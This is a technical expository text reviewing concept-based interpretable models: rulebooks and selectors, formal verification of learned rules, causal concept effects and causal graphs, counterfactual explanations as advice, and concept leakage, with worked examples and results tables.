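A linear layer over concepts meets this standard. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, trained models to recognise 50 animal species in photographs from nine concepts. One of their linear formulas gives "squirrel" the score

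−8.4 black + 4.5 grey − 1.2 stripes − 5.6 hairless − 1.7 flippers + 1.9 paws − 3.8 plains − 4.7 fierce + 2.3 solitary + 0.5

Anyone can compute this by hand, but with only these nine concepts, a linear layer classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly, compared with 97.6% for a network without concepts. With all 85 available concepts, the linear layer matched the network's accuracy, but its formulas for the 50 species, while exact, were too long for anyone to read in practice. They contained almost 13,000 concepts, weights and operators. For 200 bird species the count was about 67,000, and accuracy was still only 68.6%, compared with 81.7% for the network.

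A decision tree over concepts is also exact, and it can express combinations that a linear score can't. Like the linear layer, though, it receives only the concepts as input, so it fails when the concept list omits something important.

### A rulebook and a selector

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, tried to keep the rules readable without this loss of accuracy. Their model, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), learns a short list of rules for each class, called a rulebook. In each rule, every concept has one of three roles: positive (it must be present), negative (it must be absent) or irrelevant. Here is a rulebook for "apple" with two concepts:

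| Rule | Round | Blue | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | irrelevant | round |
| 2 | positive | negative | round and not blue |

For a new photograph, the concept encoder predicts the concepts, and a separate neural network, the selector, picks a rule based on the photograph. CMR then evaluates that rule on the predicted concepts. If the rule is true, CMR predicts "apple".

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a thermostat that has 365 knobs. Only one knob works on any given day, and a light shows which one. The owner has to understand only one knob at a time, although the thermostat can do something different every day of the year.

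During training, CMR stores each rule as a vector, which a small network decodes into probabilities for the three roles. After training, each concept gets its most likely role, so the rulebook no longer changes. The global explanation then has the form

class ⇔ (rule 1 is selected ∧ rule 1 is true) ∨ … ∨ (rule n is selected ∧ rule n is true)

DCR's summary also joins rules with OR, but it omits the conditions for selecting each rule, so its predictions can differ from DCR's. CMR's formula includes those conditions and always matches CMR's predictions, but a reader can't apply it to a new photograph without running the selector.

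### Checking a property for every input

To check the formula automatically, Debot and colleagues turn each "rule is selected" into a variable that is true or false. Let s₁ and s₂ stand for the selection of rules 1 and 2. The rulebook for "apple" becomes

(s₁ ⊕ s₂) ∧ (apple ⇔ (s₁ ∧ round) ∨ (s₂ ∧ round ∧ ¬blue))

where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true. With two concepts and two rules, there are eight cases:

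| Round | Blue | If rule 1 is selected | If rule 2 is selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | not apple | not apple |
| no | yes | not apple | not apple |
| yes | no | apple | apple |
| yes | yes | apple | not apple |

Suppose a developer wants to check that the model never predicts "apple" for something that isn't round. The first two rows contain no apples, so this property holds for every possible photograph. The property "never predict 'apple' when 'blue' is present" fails, because rule 1 accepts a round blue object. The developer can fix this by changing the role of "blue" in rule 1 to negative.

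A user can check a property such as "never 'apple' when 'blue'" by reading the rules. Each rule joins its literals with AND, so the property holds exactly when every rule for "apple" contains "not blue". More complicated properties may require a search through the combinations of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added concept. Debot and colleagues used a simple program for this search and suggest standard verification software for larger problems.

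The check makes no assumptions about the selector. A property that passes therefore holds whichever rule the selector picks, but one that fails may never cause a mistake, since the selector might never pick rule 1 for a blue object. (In practice CMR evaluates all the rules and weights the results by the selector's probabilities. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because if every rule for "apple" is false, so is any weighted combination of them.)

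However, the guarantee covers only the predicted concepts, which may not match the object. If the encoder fails to detect that a ball is blue, the repaired model can still classify the ball as an apple.

### What the checks found

Debot and colleagues verified that no rule in MNIST addition requires two different digits in the same image. They also verified that in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the model never predicts "wavy hair" for a person it detects as bald.

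The CelebA result needs a qualification. These are the rules CMR learned with 12 concepts:

| Class | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| wavy hair | all 12 concepts present | no stubble, eye bags, baldness, big nose, bushy eyebrows or chubbiness | no arched eyebrows, baldness, blond hair, blur or chubbiness |
| male | all 12 concepts present | no stubble, eye bags, baldness, blond hair, blur, brown hair or chubbiness | no baldness or blond hair |
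| black hair | all 12 concepts present | no stubble, eye bags, baldness, big lips, big nose, bushy eyebrows or chubbiness | no arched eyebrows, blond hair or blur |

Rules B and C for "wavy hair" both exclude baldness, but rule A requires it. Debot and colleagues treat rule A as always false because nobody is both bald and blond. But the encoder predicts each concept separately, so it could detect both. The property holds for 4,095 of the 4,096 possible combinations of concepts, and holds for the last one only if we assume that combination never occurs.

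Under that assumption, the same table shows that the model never predicts "male" for anyone it detects as bald or blond, which is clearly wrong. A developer could find this error with such a check, without testing any photographs. The property "never 'black hair' when 'bald'" fails because rule C for black hair doesn't mention baldness.

### When the selector does all the work

A more basic problem is that the rules for "male" conflict for anyone who is neither bald nor blond. Rule C gives "male" and rule A gives "not male", so the selector can produce either answer, and the rules don't explain its choice.

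Debot and colleagues prove that this can happen with any set of concepts. Take a rulebook with these three rules:

- a rule in which every concept is irrelevant, so it is always true
- a rule that requires every concept to be present
- a rule that requires every concept to be absent

To predict the class, the selector picks the always-true rule. To reject it, the selector picks a rule that is false for the input: the second if at least one concept is absent, or the third if all are present. CMR can therefore represent any decision that an ordinary neural network can, even if the concepts have nothing to do with the task. Debot and colleagues present this universality theorem as a strength, because a poor concept list no longer limits accuracy. But they acknowledge that with these three rules, the selector alone decides the answer.

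To avoid this, they train CMR to prefer rules that resemble the examples they cover. When an example belongs to the class, each concept contributes a factor to the selected rule's reward. The factor is 1 if the concept's role matches the example, 0.5 if the concept is irrelevant and 0 if the role contradicts the example. For a red, round apple that isn't blue, the rewards are:

| Rule | Factors for red, round and blue | Reward |
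|---|---|---|
| red, round and not blue | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
| red and round | 1 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always true | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.125 |
| red, round and blue | 1 × 1 × 0 | 0 |

If the same rule also has to cover green apples, giving "red" a positive role yields a reward of 0 for each green apple, so making "red" irrelevant is better. The rule then lists what the apples it covers have in common.

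The reward has no effect on examples outside the class, for which any rule that evaluates to false is sufficient. This explains the CelebA rules that require all 12 concepts. Another setting controls how much accuracy counts relative to the reward. For CelebA, Debot and colleagues used the highest of the six values they tried.

Training doesn't always prevent trivial rules. When "five o'clock shadow" was the only concept, CMR learned exactly the three rules from the proof for each of its three classes. Debot and colleagues agree that these rules aren't meaningful, but no other rules exist with one concept and three roles.

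The results on restaurant reviews are more worrying because the 12 concepts (food, ambience, service and noise, each good, bad or unknown) are relevant to the task. For "negative", CMR learned one always-true rule, three rules that require the food to be good, bad and unknown at once, and three informative rules. The always-true rule means that a property such as "never predict 'negative' when the food is good" can't hold. The informative rules don't separate the classes well either. Every review that satisfies a particular one of them also satisfies a rule for "positive" that requires bad food.

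### Accuracy and recovery of known rules

Debot and colleagues compared CMR with other task predictors on six tasks. In the second addition task, they removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1. The table shows the percentage of inputs for which a model got every class right, except in the birds column. That column covers ten species and shows how well the model ranks the right birds above the wrong ones, where a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

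| Task predictor | Addition | Addition without 0 and 1 | Even or odd | Faces | Birds | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| Decision tree | 96.7 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 83.2 |
| DCR | 90.7 | 92.2 | 99.0 | 35.7 | 50.0 | 67.3 |
| CMR | 97.3 | 94.7 | 99.1 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 85.1 |
| Network without concepts | 83.3 | 83.3 | 99.2 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 88.7 |

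CMR clearly beats the linear layer and the tree where the concepts are incomplete, as in the second addition task and the faces.

The linear layer's zeros come partly from the set-up, which treats each of the 19 sums as a separate yes-or-no question. A linear score can't separate the digit pairs that sum to 1 from those that don't, because 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 do but 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 don't. A linear layer can add perfectly if it instead picks the sum with the highest score. For digits a and b, it could give each sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s², which is highest when s = a + b.

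The correct rules are known for two of the tasks, addition and deciding whether a coloured digit is even or odd, and CMR found all of them in every run. It also learned that colour is irrelevant in the second task. When the rulebook was too small to hold every pair of digits, CMR merged some pairs into one rule. Debot and colleagues then added all but one of the missing rules by hand and continued training, after which CMR corrected its merged rules.

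De Santis and colleagues got much worse results with long concept lists. On all 200 bird species with 112 concepts, CMR was right about 0.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With a small subset of the concepts, its accuracy rose to 61%. They blame the AND rules, in which a single wrong concept makes the whole rule false. If a rule uses all 112 concepts and the encoder gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 112 are right for only 32% of images. At 95% per concept, this falls to 0.3%.

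Training may also have contributed, because De Santis and colleagues trained the rules on the true concept labels, so CMR couldn't learn which concepts its encoder often gets wrong. For birds, faces and reviews, Debot and colleagues trained on the predicted concepts to make CMR more robust to such errors. Either way, the universality theorem guarantees only that accurate rulebooks and selectors exist, not that training will find them.

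### How much of the choice stays hidden?

In the addition task without concepts for 0 and 1, the encoder detects a 3 and no other known digit for both 3 + 0 and 3 + 1. CMR's rulebooks for the sums 3 and 4 both contain a rule with this condition, so only the selector, which takes the images as input, can distinguish the two cases. A user who asks why the sum is 4 learns that there is a 3 and no other known digit, which would explain a sum of 3 equally well.

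In another experiment, Debot and colleagues gave CMR the rules of a decision tree and stopped it from learning any of its own. CMR was still more accurate than the tree, so its selector must have added something the rules lacked.

DCR is harder to check before use than CMR. Its networks build a new rule for each input, and with 12 concepts they have 3¹², or 531,441, combinations of roles to choose from. De Santis and colleagues describe DCR as the limiting case of a rulebook with infinitely many rules. Checking that DCR never predicts "apple" when "blue" is present would mean showing that its networks never build a rule for "apple" without "not blue". CMR's selector is just as opaque, but it can only choose from a few rules that people can read in advance. *CLMN* (2025), which builds rules for text much as DCR does, suggests that a classifier based on the rules alone would perform badly because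 it would ignore the text's other features.

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) chooses rules with an explicit probability formula instead of a neural network. The formula combines the predicted concepts and class with test results on how reliable those predictions are, so a person could recompute the choice. However, the predicted class is one of the formula's inputs, so the chosen rule explains a prediction the model has already made. Scores for rules of different lengths are also hard to compare because they rest on different evidence.

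### Rules for the concepts themselves

CMR's rules use concepts that an opaque encoder still predicts. H-CMR, the model in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, also uses rules to predict concepts. Its encoder predicts only a few source concepts, and rules such as "black throat if not yellow throat" predict the others. H-CMR may then use these predictions in rules for further concepts and for the class.

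H-CMR avoids circular definitions by learning a priority for each concept and allowing a rule to use only concepts of higher priority than the one it predicts. If a user corrects a concept, the correction can spread to every concept that depends on it. In the experiments, this made corrections far more effective than in models that predict each concept separately, and accuracy before corrections was similar.

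Some of the learned rules are sensible, such as "the sum is 7 if the digits are 5 and 2". Others look more like coincidences in the training data, such as "hooves if long neck". The rule for black throats is false for a bird with a white throat, so the selector has to pick another rule.

H-CMR has a selector for every concept it predicts with rules, and each selector can determine the prediction by itself. It needs only two rules, such as "black throat if yellow throat" and "black throat if not yellow throat". For any bird, one rule is true and the other false, so the selector can produce either answer by choosing between them. The paper explains how to verify properties that link several concepts, for example that a bird with black wings is never labelled "white wings" or "pigeon", but reports no such test.

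### From rules to formulas

De Santis and colleagues replace CMR's rules with other kinds of formula. In one version, the selector picks one of several linear layers, which are less affected by a wrong concept than AND rules are. This version reached about 70% on the 200 bird species.

With nine concepts for 50 animals, adding a second linear layer raised accuracy from 74.2% to 97.3%. A neural network that received only the nine concepts reached just 74.5%, so almost all of the improvement must come from information the selector extracts from the photograph rather than from the second layer itself. De Santis and colleagues list the opaque selector as a limitation of their method.

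Another version searches for a formula built from operations that the user understands. For images of a swinging pendulum, the horizontal position of the ball is 8 sin θ + 10, where θ is the pendulum's angle. The search found this formula with the constants 8.00006 and 9.99994. One formula covers every image, so the user doesn't need an explanation of why a particular rule was chosen. Restricting the search to addition, subtraction and multiplication, for a user who doesn't know trigonometry, made the formula about three times as long and raised its average error from 0.46 to 2.12.

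## Does changing a concept in the model match changing it in the world?

A formula can match a model's predictions exactly and still mislead someone who wants to act on it. Suppose a patient learns that her predicted risk would have been lower if one of her concept values had been different. She could take this in two ways:

- The model's output would change if this concept value changed.
- The outcome would change if she herself changed.

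A standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) supports only claims about how its prediction responds to a change in a concept's value inside the model. Anyone can check such a claim by overwriting the value and rerunning the task predictor. How the prediction would change if the concept changed in the world also depends on how concepts influence one another outside the model, which a standard CBM doesn't represent.

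### Exercise, blood pressure and age

Suppose a CBM predicts the risk of heart disease from medical records, using the concepts regular exercise, high blood pressure and age over 60. Its task predictor uses only the blood pressure concept and predicts "high risk" exactly when blood pressure is high. One patient is 65, doesn't exercise and has high blood pressure. Suppose also that regular exercise would bring her blood pressure back to normal.

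| Change | Exercise | High blood pressure | Over 60 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes | yes | high risk |
| flip "exercise" in the model | yes | yes | yes | high risk |
| flip "high blood pressure" in the model | no | no | yes | low risk |
| the patient takes up exercise | yes | no | yes | low risk |

Flipping the "exercise" concept in the model doesn't change the prediction, so a search for the smallest counterfactual would never include it. But if a patient starts exercising, her blood pressure falls, the encoder detects this in her next records, and the prediction changes.

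Changing a concept in the world can change a model's prediction without changing the outcome the model is supposed to predict. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) describes a model that attributes lung cancer to two concepts, "smoker" and "cough". Flipping "cough" lowers the predicted risk, so a reader might conclude that coughing less would protect a patient. If the patient took cough medicine, the encoder might no longer detect a cough and the predicted risk might fall, but her actual risk of cancer would stay the same.

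Both errors occur because every concept in a standard CBM feeds directly into the class prediction, and overwriting one concept leaves the others unchanged.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure of how much a concept C matters to a classifier f:

effect of C = E[ f(image) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(image) | do(C = 0) ]

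E stands for the average over images, and do(C = 1) means that someone sets the concept to 1 from outside, rather than selecting images where it is already 1. The difference matters because concepts can be related to other factors. For example, people who exercise may also be younger, so comparing them with people who don't would mix the effect of exercise with that of age. For a concept with more than two values, such as colour, the measure compares one base value with the others.

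In this definition, C is changed in the process that generates the images, so anything that depends on C changes with it. The whole classifier then runs on the new image. Many papers on concept-based models use the same name for a different measurement, in which they set the concept value inside the model.

Changing a concept in the model can have a different effect from changing it in the world. Suppose that 50 out of 100 patients would have high blood pressure if none of them exercised, and 30 would if all of them did. If the encoder is accurate, the effect of exercise on the prediction "high risk" is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. But changing the value of "exercise" inside the table's CBM has an effect of 0.

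Measuring the effect of a real change requires pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, and such pairs rarely exist. *CEBaB* (2022) provides them for restaurant reviews. Starting from 2,299 reviews, people rewrote what a review said about the food, service, ambience or noise, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. These pairs make it possible to compare the real change in a model's prediction with the change that an explanation method estimated. In the paper's tests, most of the leading concept-based methods did no better than a simple baseline.

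### A misleading colour

In the CF-CBM paper, Dominici and colleagues used the causal concept effect to test whether a model relied on a misleading cue. Their images contain squares, ellipses and hearts, and the class is positive if there is at least one square or heart. Colour is not part of this definition, but they made it correlate with the class. The objects were green in 85% of the positive images and red or blue in 85% of the negative ones.

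They compared a CF-CBM with a standard CBM that had a separate counterfactual generator. The table shows the average effect of each concept over five training runs, with the standard error:

| Concept | Standard CBM | CF-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | 0.16 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.15 |
| Shape 2 | 0.13 ± 0.03 | 0.18 ± 0.08 |
| Shape 3 | 0.16 ± 0.03 | 0.32 ± 0.09 |
| Two objects | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.16 ± 0.07 |
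| Colour | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |

Colour mattered as much as any shape in the standard CBM but hardly at all in the CF-CBM. Dominici and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards counterfactuals that reach the requested class with few changes. If changing the shape is enough, a task predictor that also needs a change of colour adds an extra change to the counterfactual.

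The drop for colour is large compared with the errors, but the effect of the number of objects rose from 0.04 to 0.16, even though that isn't part of the class definition either. An image with two objects is probably more likely to include a square or a heart, so the CF-CBM may have replaced one indirect cue with another.

Joint training produces a different model, so the effect of 0.02 isn't evidence in favour of the standard CBM. These effects come from changing concepts, so they don't rule out an effect of colour on the encoder. A model whose task predictor doesn't use "green" may still misclassify a green ellipse as a heart.

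### Concepts that tend to occur together

A model can carry a change through to other concepts by learning which ones tend to occur together. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a yellow warbler, where the model fails to detect that the bird's main colour is yellow. When the user corrects this, a standard CBM changes only that value. The stochastic CBM (SCBM) also raises the score for a yellow crown, because a bird that is mainly yellow is more likely to have one.

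An SCBM predicts an average score for each concept, as well as a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly the scores vary together. It learns both from the concept labels. If the user changes the score of concept A, the expected score of concept B becomes

new B = old B + (covariance of A and B / variance of A) × change in A

Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. The score for "mainly yellow" is −1 and the score for "yellow crown" is −0.5. If the correction raises the first score by 3, to 2, the second rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, to 1.9. Applying the sigmoid function to the second score gives "yellow crown" a truth degree of 0.38 before the correction and 0.87 after it.

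Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested SCBMs on artificial data, on the 200 bird species and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for which CLIP provided the concept labels. Before any corrections, the version that predicts a new covariance matrix for each image classified 69.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 67.7% for a comparable standard CBM. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 71.7% and 69.7%. Its accuracy then rose faster as users' corrections came in, especially over the first few. (The corrections were simulated with the true labels.)

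None of the experiments tested what happens when the learned covariance is wrong. An American goldfinch has a yellow body and a black cap, so the correction that helps with the warbler could make predictions for the goldfinch worse. The bird data may hide such problems, because each bird has the same concept labels as the rest of its species. With the noisier CLIP labels, when the concepts to correct were chosen at random, the first few corrections improved the concept predictions without a matching improvement in the class predictions.

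*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2025 follow-up, adds a covariance matrix to an existing CBM without retraining it from scratch. It also proposes making several random corrections for each example during training and averaging the loss.

### Learning a fact and changing it

Covariance is symmetric, so if correcting "mainly yellow" raises an SCBM's score for "yellow crown", correcting "yellow crown" also raises its score for "mainly yellow". In the world, changing an effect doesn't change its cause. A tablet that lowers a patient's blood pressure doesn't make her exercise, but an SCBM that has learned that exercise goes with lower blood pressure would raise its score for exercise when someone lowers the score for high blood pressure.

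When a user changes the value of one concept, whether the model should update related concepts depends on why the user changed it. If a doctor corrects a wrong blood pressure reading to a normal one, she has learned a fact about the patient. Normal blood pressure is some evidence that he exercises, so updating "exercise" is reasonable. If she instead asks what would happen if a tablet lowered his blood pressure, the same update is wrong.

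A causal model that passes changes only from causes to effects has the opposite weakness. It handles the question about the tablet correctly, but when the doctor corrects the reading, it leaves "exercise" unchanged, even though the corrected reading is evidence about exercise. To get both cases right, a model has to treat corrections and experiments differently.

### Putting the concepts in a causal graph

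In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) arrange the concepts and the class in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects and no cycles. Their model, the Causal CGM, computes each variable from its parents and an embedding of the input. If a user sets a variable, the model cuts the arrows that lead into it and recomputes everything downstream.

The model uses three steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to compute what would have happened to this patient. Suppose that blood pressure is 125, plus 15 for people who don't exercise, plus a personal amount u, and that 140 or more counts as high.

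1. Work out u from what is known. A patient who doesn't exercise and has a reading of 145 has u = 5.
2. Set "exercise" to true.
3. Recompute the effects and keep u fixed. The reading becomes 125 + 5 = 130, which is normal.

Another patient who doesn't exercise has a reading of 160, so his u is 20. With exercise, his reading would be 145, which is still high. The same change is enough for one patient but not the other, which an average effect wouldn't show. In a Causal CGM, the embeddings take the place of u.

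The model can learn the graph during training, with a penalty for cycles and a threshold that removes weak arrows. Alternatively, a causal discovery algorithm first looks for a graph that fits the statistical pattern in the concept labels, and the model then has to use that graph.

On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, accuracy averaged over all concepts and the class was 78.2% with the learned graph, 78.4% with the discovered graph and 79.0% for a standard CBM. Dominici and colleagues also damaged the inputs and then corrected concepts one at a time. After seven corrections, the Causal CGM's accuracy on the uncorrected values had risen by about 15 percentage points. The standard CBM needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain. The two tests weren't quite equivalent, because they started with the concepts that had the most descendants in the Causal CGM and with the worst-predicted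 concepts in the CBM.

Another experiment tested "blocking". If A influences B and B influences the class, fixing B should remove any influence of A that runs through B. In the Causal CGM, the remaining effect was exactly 0 on all four datasets, while in the standard CBM 98% to 100% of it remained. This confirms that the model does what its graph shows, but the result was guaranteed because the model has no other path from A to the class.

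### When the model's graph is not the world's

Dominici and colleagues state that a Causal CGM's graph describes how the model reaches its predictions, which may differ from how the world works. A model could predict heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking, even though in reality smoking causes lung cancer. Setting "smoking" to false in such a model would leave "lung cancer" unchanged.

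This happened in one of their own experiments, which used images built so that a heart on the right is always large, a heart at the top is always red, and the class is positive for large red objects. The discovery algorithm recovered these rules. The model that learned its own graph found the correct rule for the class but derived the shape from the size and the colour from the shape. Its accuracy was 99.4%, the same as with the correct graph. A user who asked this model what would happen if the object were small could get an answer in which the shape also changed.

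No one knows the true graph for CelebA. Dominici and colleagues show a smiling person without lipstick and ask what would change if she wore some. The model predicts that she would also be attractive and wear heavy makeup. These attributes often occur together in celebrity portraits, but a person can put on lipstick without putting on other makeup.

The answer also depends on which graph the model uses. In the discovered graph, "lipstick" is a cause of "attractive", which fits the answer above. In the learned graph, the arrow points the other way, so adding lipstick would not change "attractive". Both models were trained on the same photographs and are about equally accurate.

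Training a Causal CGM again can produce a different graph. Dominici and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, because each graph correctly describes its own model, and a user can inspect several models and choose the fairest. That is a good defence if the user is auditing a model, but it means that the graph is no evidence of what lipstick does in the world.

### Building the graph from data and text

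De Felice and colleagues aim for a causal graph that matches the world. Their model, the causally reliable CBM (C²BM), can use a graph drawn by experts, but they also propose a way to build one automatically. A causal discovery algorithm first produces a graph, leaving an edge undirected if the data don't determine its direction. A language model then uses relevant documents to either give each undirected edge a direction or delete it. The procedure queries the language model ten times about each of these edges and uses the most frequent answer.

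To check the result, they used five published networks whose true graphs are known, and generated 10,000 examples from each. The table shows the number of wrong edges. A standard CBM counts as a graph in which every concept points directly to the class:

| Network | Subject | True edges | Standard CBM | Discovery alone | With language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | lung disease | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
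| Sachs | proteins in cells | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | car insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm | patient monitoring | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder | hail forecasts | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The procedure gets much closer to the truth than a standard CBM does, but it still gets a third of Hailfinder's edges wrong. The language model helped most on the protein data and not at all on Hailfinder. When it drew the whole Insurance graph without the discovery algorithm, it made 351 mistakes, the highest number possible.

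The results could be worse on a hospital's own data, because the five networks have been public for years and may have been in the language model's training data. The number of wrong edges also rose with less data, from 18 to 47 for Insurance and from 22 to 56 for Hailfinder when there were 100 examples instead of 10,000.

When its graph is right, a C²BM can remove an influence that a standard CBM can't. De Felice and colleagues invented a hiring manager who considers people qualified if they are attractive or wear makeup and lipstick, and hires qualified people with a pointy nose. Fixing "qualified" should therefore end the influence of "attractive" on the hiring decision. That influence fell to 0 in the C²BM but rose from 12.3% to 21.9% in a CBM with a linear task predictor.

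A correct graph doesn't repair the encoder, though. In another experiment, all the odd digits were green in the training images, but all the even digits were green in the test images. The discovery algorithm connected colour with oddness, and the language model correctly deleted that edge. The C²BM still failed on the test images, like every other model, because its encoder had learned the link with colour. Its accuracy reached about 90% only when the researchers corrected the model's value for the digit, which was the largest improvement of any model.

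### Why accuracy cannot reveal a wrong graph

De Felice and colleagues also altered the graph by reversing, adding and removing edges. On all five networks, the C²BM was at most 1.6 percentage points less accurate with every edge altered than with 5% of them altered. The paper presents this as robustness, which is fair for prediction, but it is a problem for explanation because a user can't tell from the model's accuracy whether its graph is right.

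A C²BM computes each concept as a weighted sum of its parents, which is easy to read, but a neural network sets new weights for each input. Suppose the only parent of "high blood pressure" is an unrelated concept, "owns a bicycle pump". The network can still produce almost any score for blood pressure by adjusting the weight. De Felice and colleagues prove that a C²BM can therefore approximate any function of the input, whatever its graph. CMR's selector is similarly flexible.

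If the user then flips "owns a bicycle pump", the model multiplies the new value by that weight, and its prediction for blood pressure changes. Training doesn't ensure that this change is correct, because it only rewards the right score for patients as they are. De Felice and colleagues write that they don't claim to find the true equations, but consider their approximation sufficient for reliable interventions. They test interventions by replacing wrong concept values with true ones, which measures how well the model uses corrections, and leave counterfactual questions to future work.

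Testing a claim about what happens when a concept changes in the world requires data from real changes. For the patient in the table, that could be a trial that assigns some people to an exercise programme and measures their blood pressure afterwards. Without such data, a causal graph is an assumption. Writing it down is still better, because a cardiologist can object to an arrow from "cough" to "lung cancer" but can't see the assumptions in a standard CBM.

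### From a counterfactual to advice

The difference matters most when people act on an explanation. Dominici and colleagues suggest that applicants could act on a CF-CBM's explanations. In their example, someone who wants a loan learns that she would have to save 10% more each month. This works only if saving more doesn't change her other values. If she saves more by paying off her debts more slowly, the bank may refuse her again.

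The first assumption Barocas and colleagues identify behind such advice is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Nobody can become younger, and "have lower blood pressure" is a goal rather than an action. A designer can forbid changes to age, but that doesn't make the remaining changes actions. The usual measures of plausibility don't help much either, because a combination of concepts can be common in the training data even when a particular applicant can't achieve it.

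Another assumption is that the difficulty of a change can be estimated from the data. Under Wachter and colleagues' distance, a change counts as small if people differ widely in that feature. Incomes differ widely, so a rise in income counts as small, but a carer who can work only ten hours a week may find it very hard to earn more. Offering several counterfactuals lets her choose the easiest. Asking about her circumstances would give better advice, but Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because an explanation meant to respect her autonomy would require the bank to learn much more about her private life.

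The advice also assumes that the feature matters only for this decision and that the model will stay the same. Moving to a cheaper area might improve someone's credit score but make her lose her job. By the time she has moved, the bank may have retrained its model.

One reply is that a counterfactual doesn't have to be advice. Wachter and colleagues also want people to be able to understand and contest a decision, and for that it's enough to know how the model's output would change. A woman who learns that a bank's model would have approved her loan if she were a man can't act on this, but she has strong grounds for a complaint, whether or not changing her gender would really have changed her income as well. Problems begin when the bank presents the same kind of statement as a way to get the loan.

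The EU Court of Justice considered explanations of this kind in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, after a customer was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough. The court added that it could be enough to tell them to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual from a standard CBM could provide this because it concerns only the model's output, but it wouldn't establish what would happen if the customer actually changed.

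## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

Counterfactuals and rules use concept names, such as "bone spurs", but the model computes with the numbers those names label. An explanation can describe the numbers correctly and still mislead if the numbers measure something other than what the names suggest.

### Concepts that the input lacks

Suppose a model grades a knee as "severe" exactly when it detects both a narrow joint space and bone spurs, and it detects spurs in a knee that has none. This rule and the counterfactual "without bone spurs, the grade would have been mild" are both true of the model, but they rely on a finding the patient doesn't have. A radiologist can catch this error by checking the X-ray for the spurs mentioned in the counterfactual. A concept the model fails to detect is harder to notice, because the explanation may not mention it.

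Average accuracy can hide errors in detecting rare concepts. An encoder that never detects a concept found in 2% of images is still right about it 98% of the time.

Labels from pretrained models are another source of error. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with the reference labels of Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes with coloured objects), the celebrity portraits and the birds. Precision is the share of concepts marked "present" that really are present, and recall is the share of present concepts that the model finds.

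| Labelling model | Shapes3d: precision / recall | Portraits: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels were worst for the simplest pictures, perhaps because computer-generated scenes don't look like the photographs these models learned from. Newer and larger models would probably do better.

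Debole and colleagues also trained concept-based models on such labels. On Shapes3d, the models had to detect whether a picture contains a red pill. A label-free CBM reached an F1 score of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a standard CBM trained on the true concepts. But its concept predictions scored only 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the standard CBM. (The paper calls this score the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing would give 0.5, so the low values are probably on a different scale.) Since the label-free model detected the red pill despite predicting the concepts poorly, its concept scores must have carried information beyond what their names describe.

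### Two scores that both read "present"

Leakage can occur even when every concept is correct. Suppose a model distinguishes leopards from cheetahs by a single concept, "spots". Both animals have spots, but the encoder gives leopards a score of 0.9 and cheetahs a score of 0.6 because cheetahs' spots are smaller and simpler. The task predictor computes 10 × spots − 7.5 and predicts "leopard" if the result is above 0.

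| Photograph | "Spots" score | Reads as | Result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leopard | 0.9 | present | 1.5 | leopard |
| cheetah | 0.6 | present | −1.5 | cheetah |
| leopard, "spots" set to 0 | 0 | absent | −7.5 | cheetah |
| cheetah, "spots" set to 1 | 1 | present | 2.5 | leopard |

The model's predictions are always correct and its concept accuracy is 100%, but its explanations are misleading. For the leopard, the counterfactual is "without spots, the model would have predicted a cheetah". This passes the validity check, but a reader would conclude that cheetahs have no spots. If every animal in the training data had spots, the task predictor was also never trained on a spots score near 0, so its prediction for such a score is an extrapolation.

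For the cheetah, changing "spots" from present to absent leaves the prediction the same, so a search over truth values finds no counterfactual. If a user confirms that the cheetah has spots by setting the score to 1, the prediction becomes wrong.

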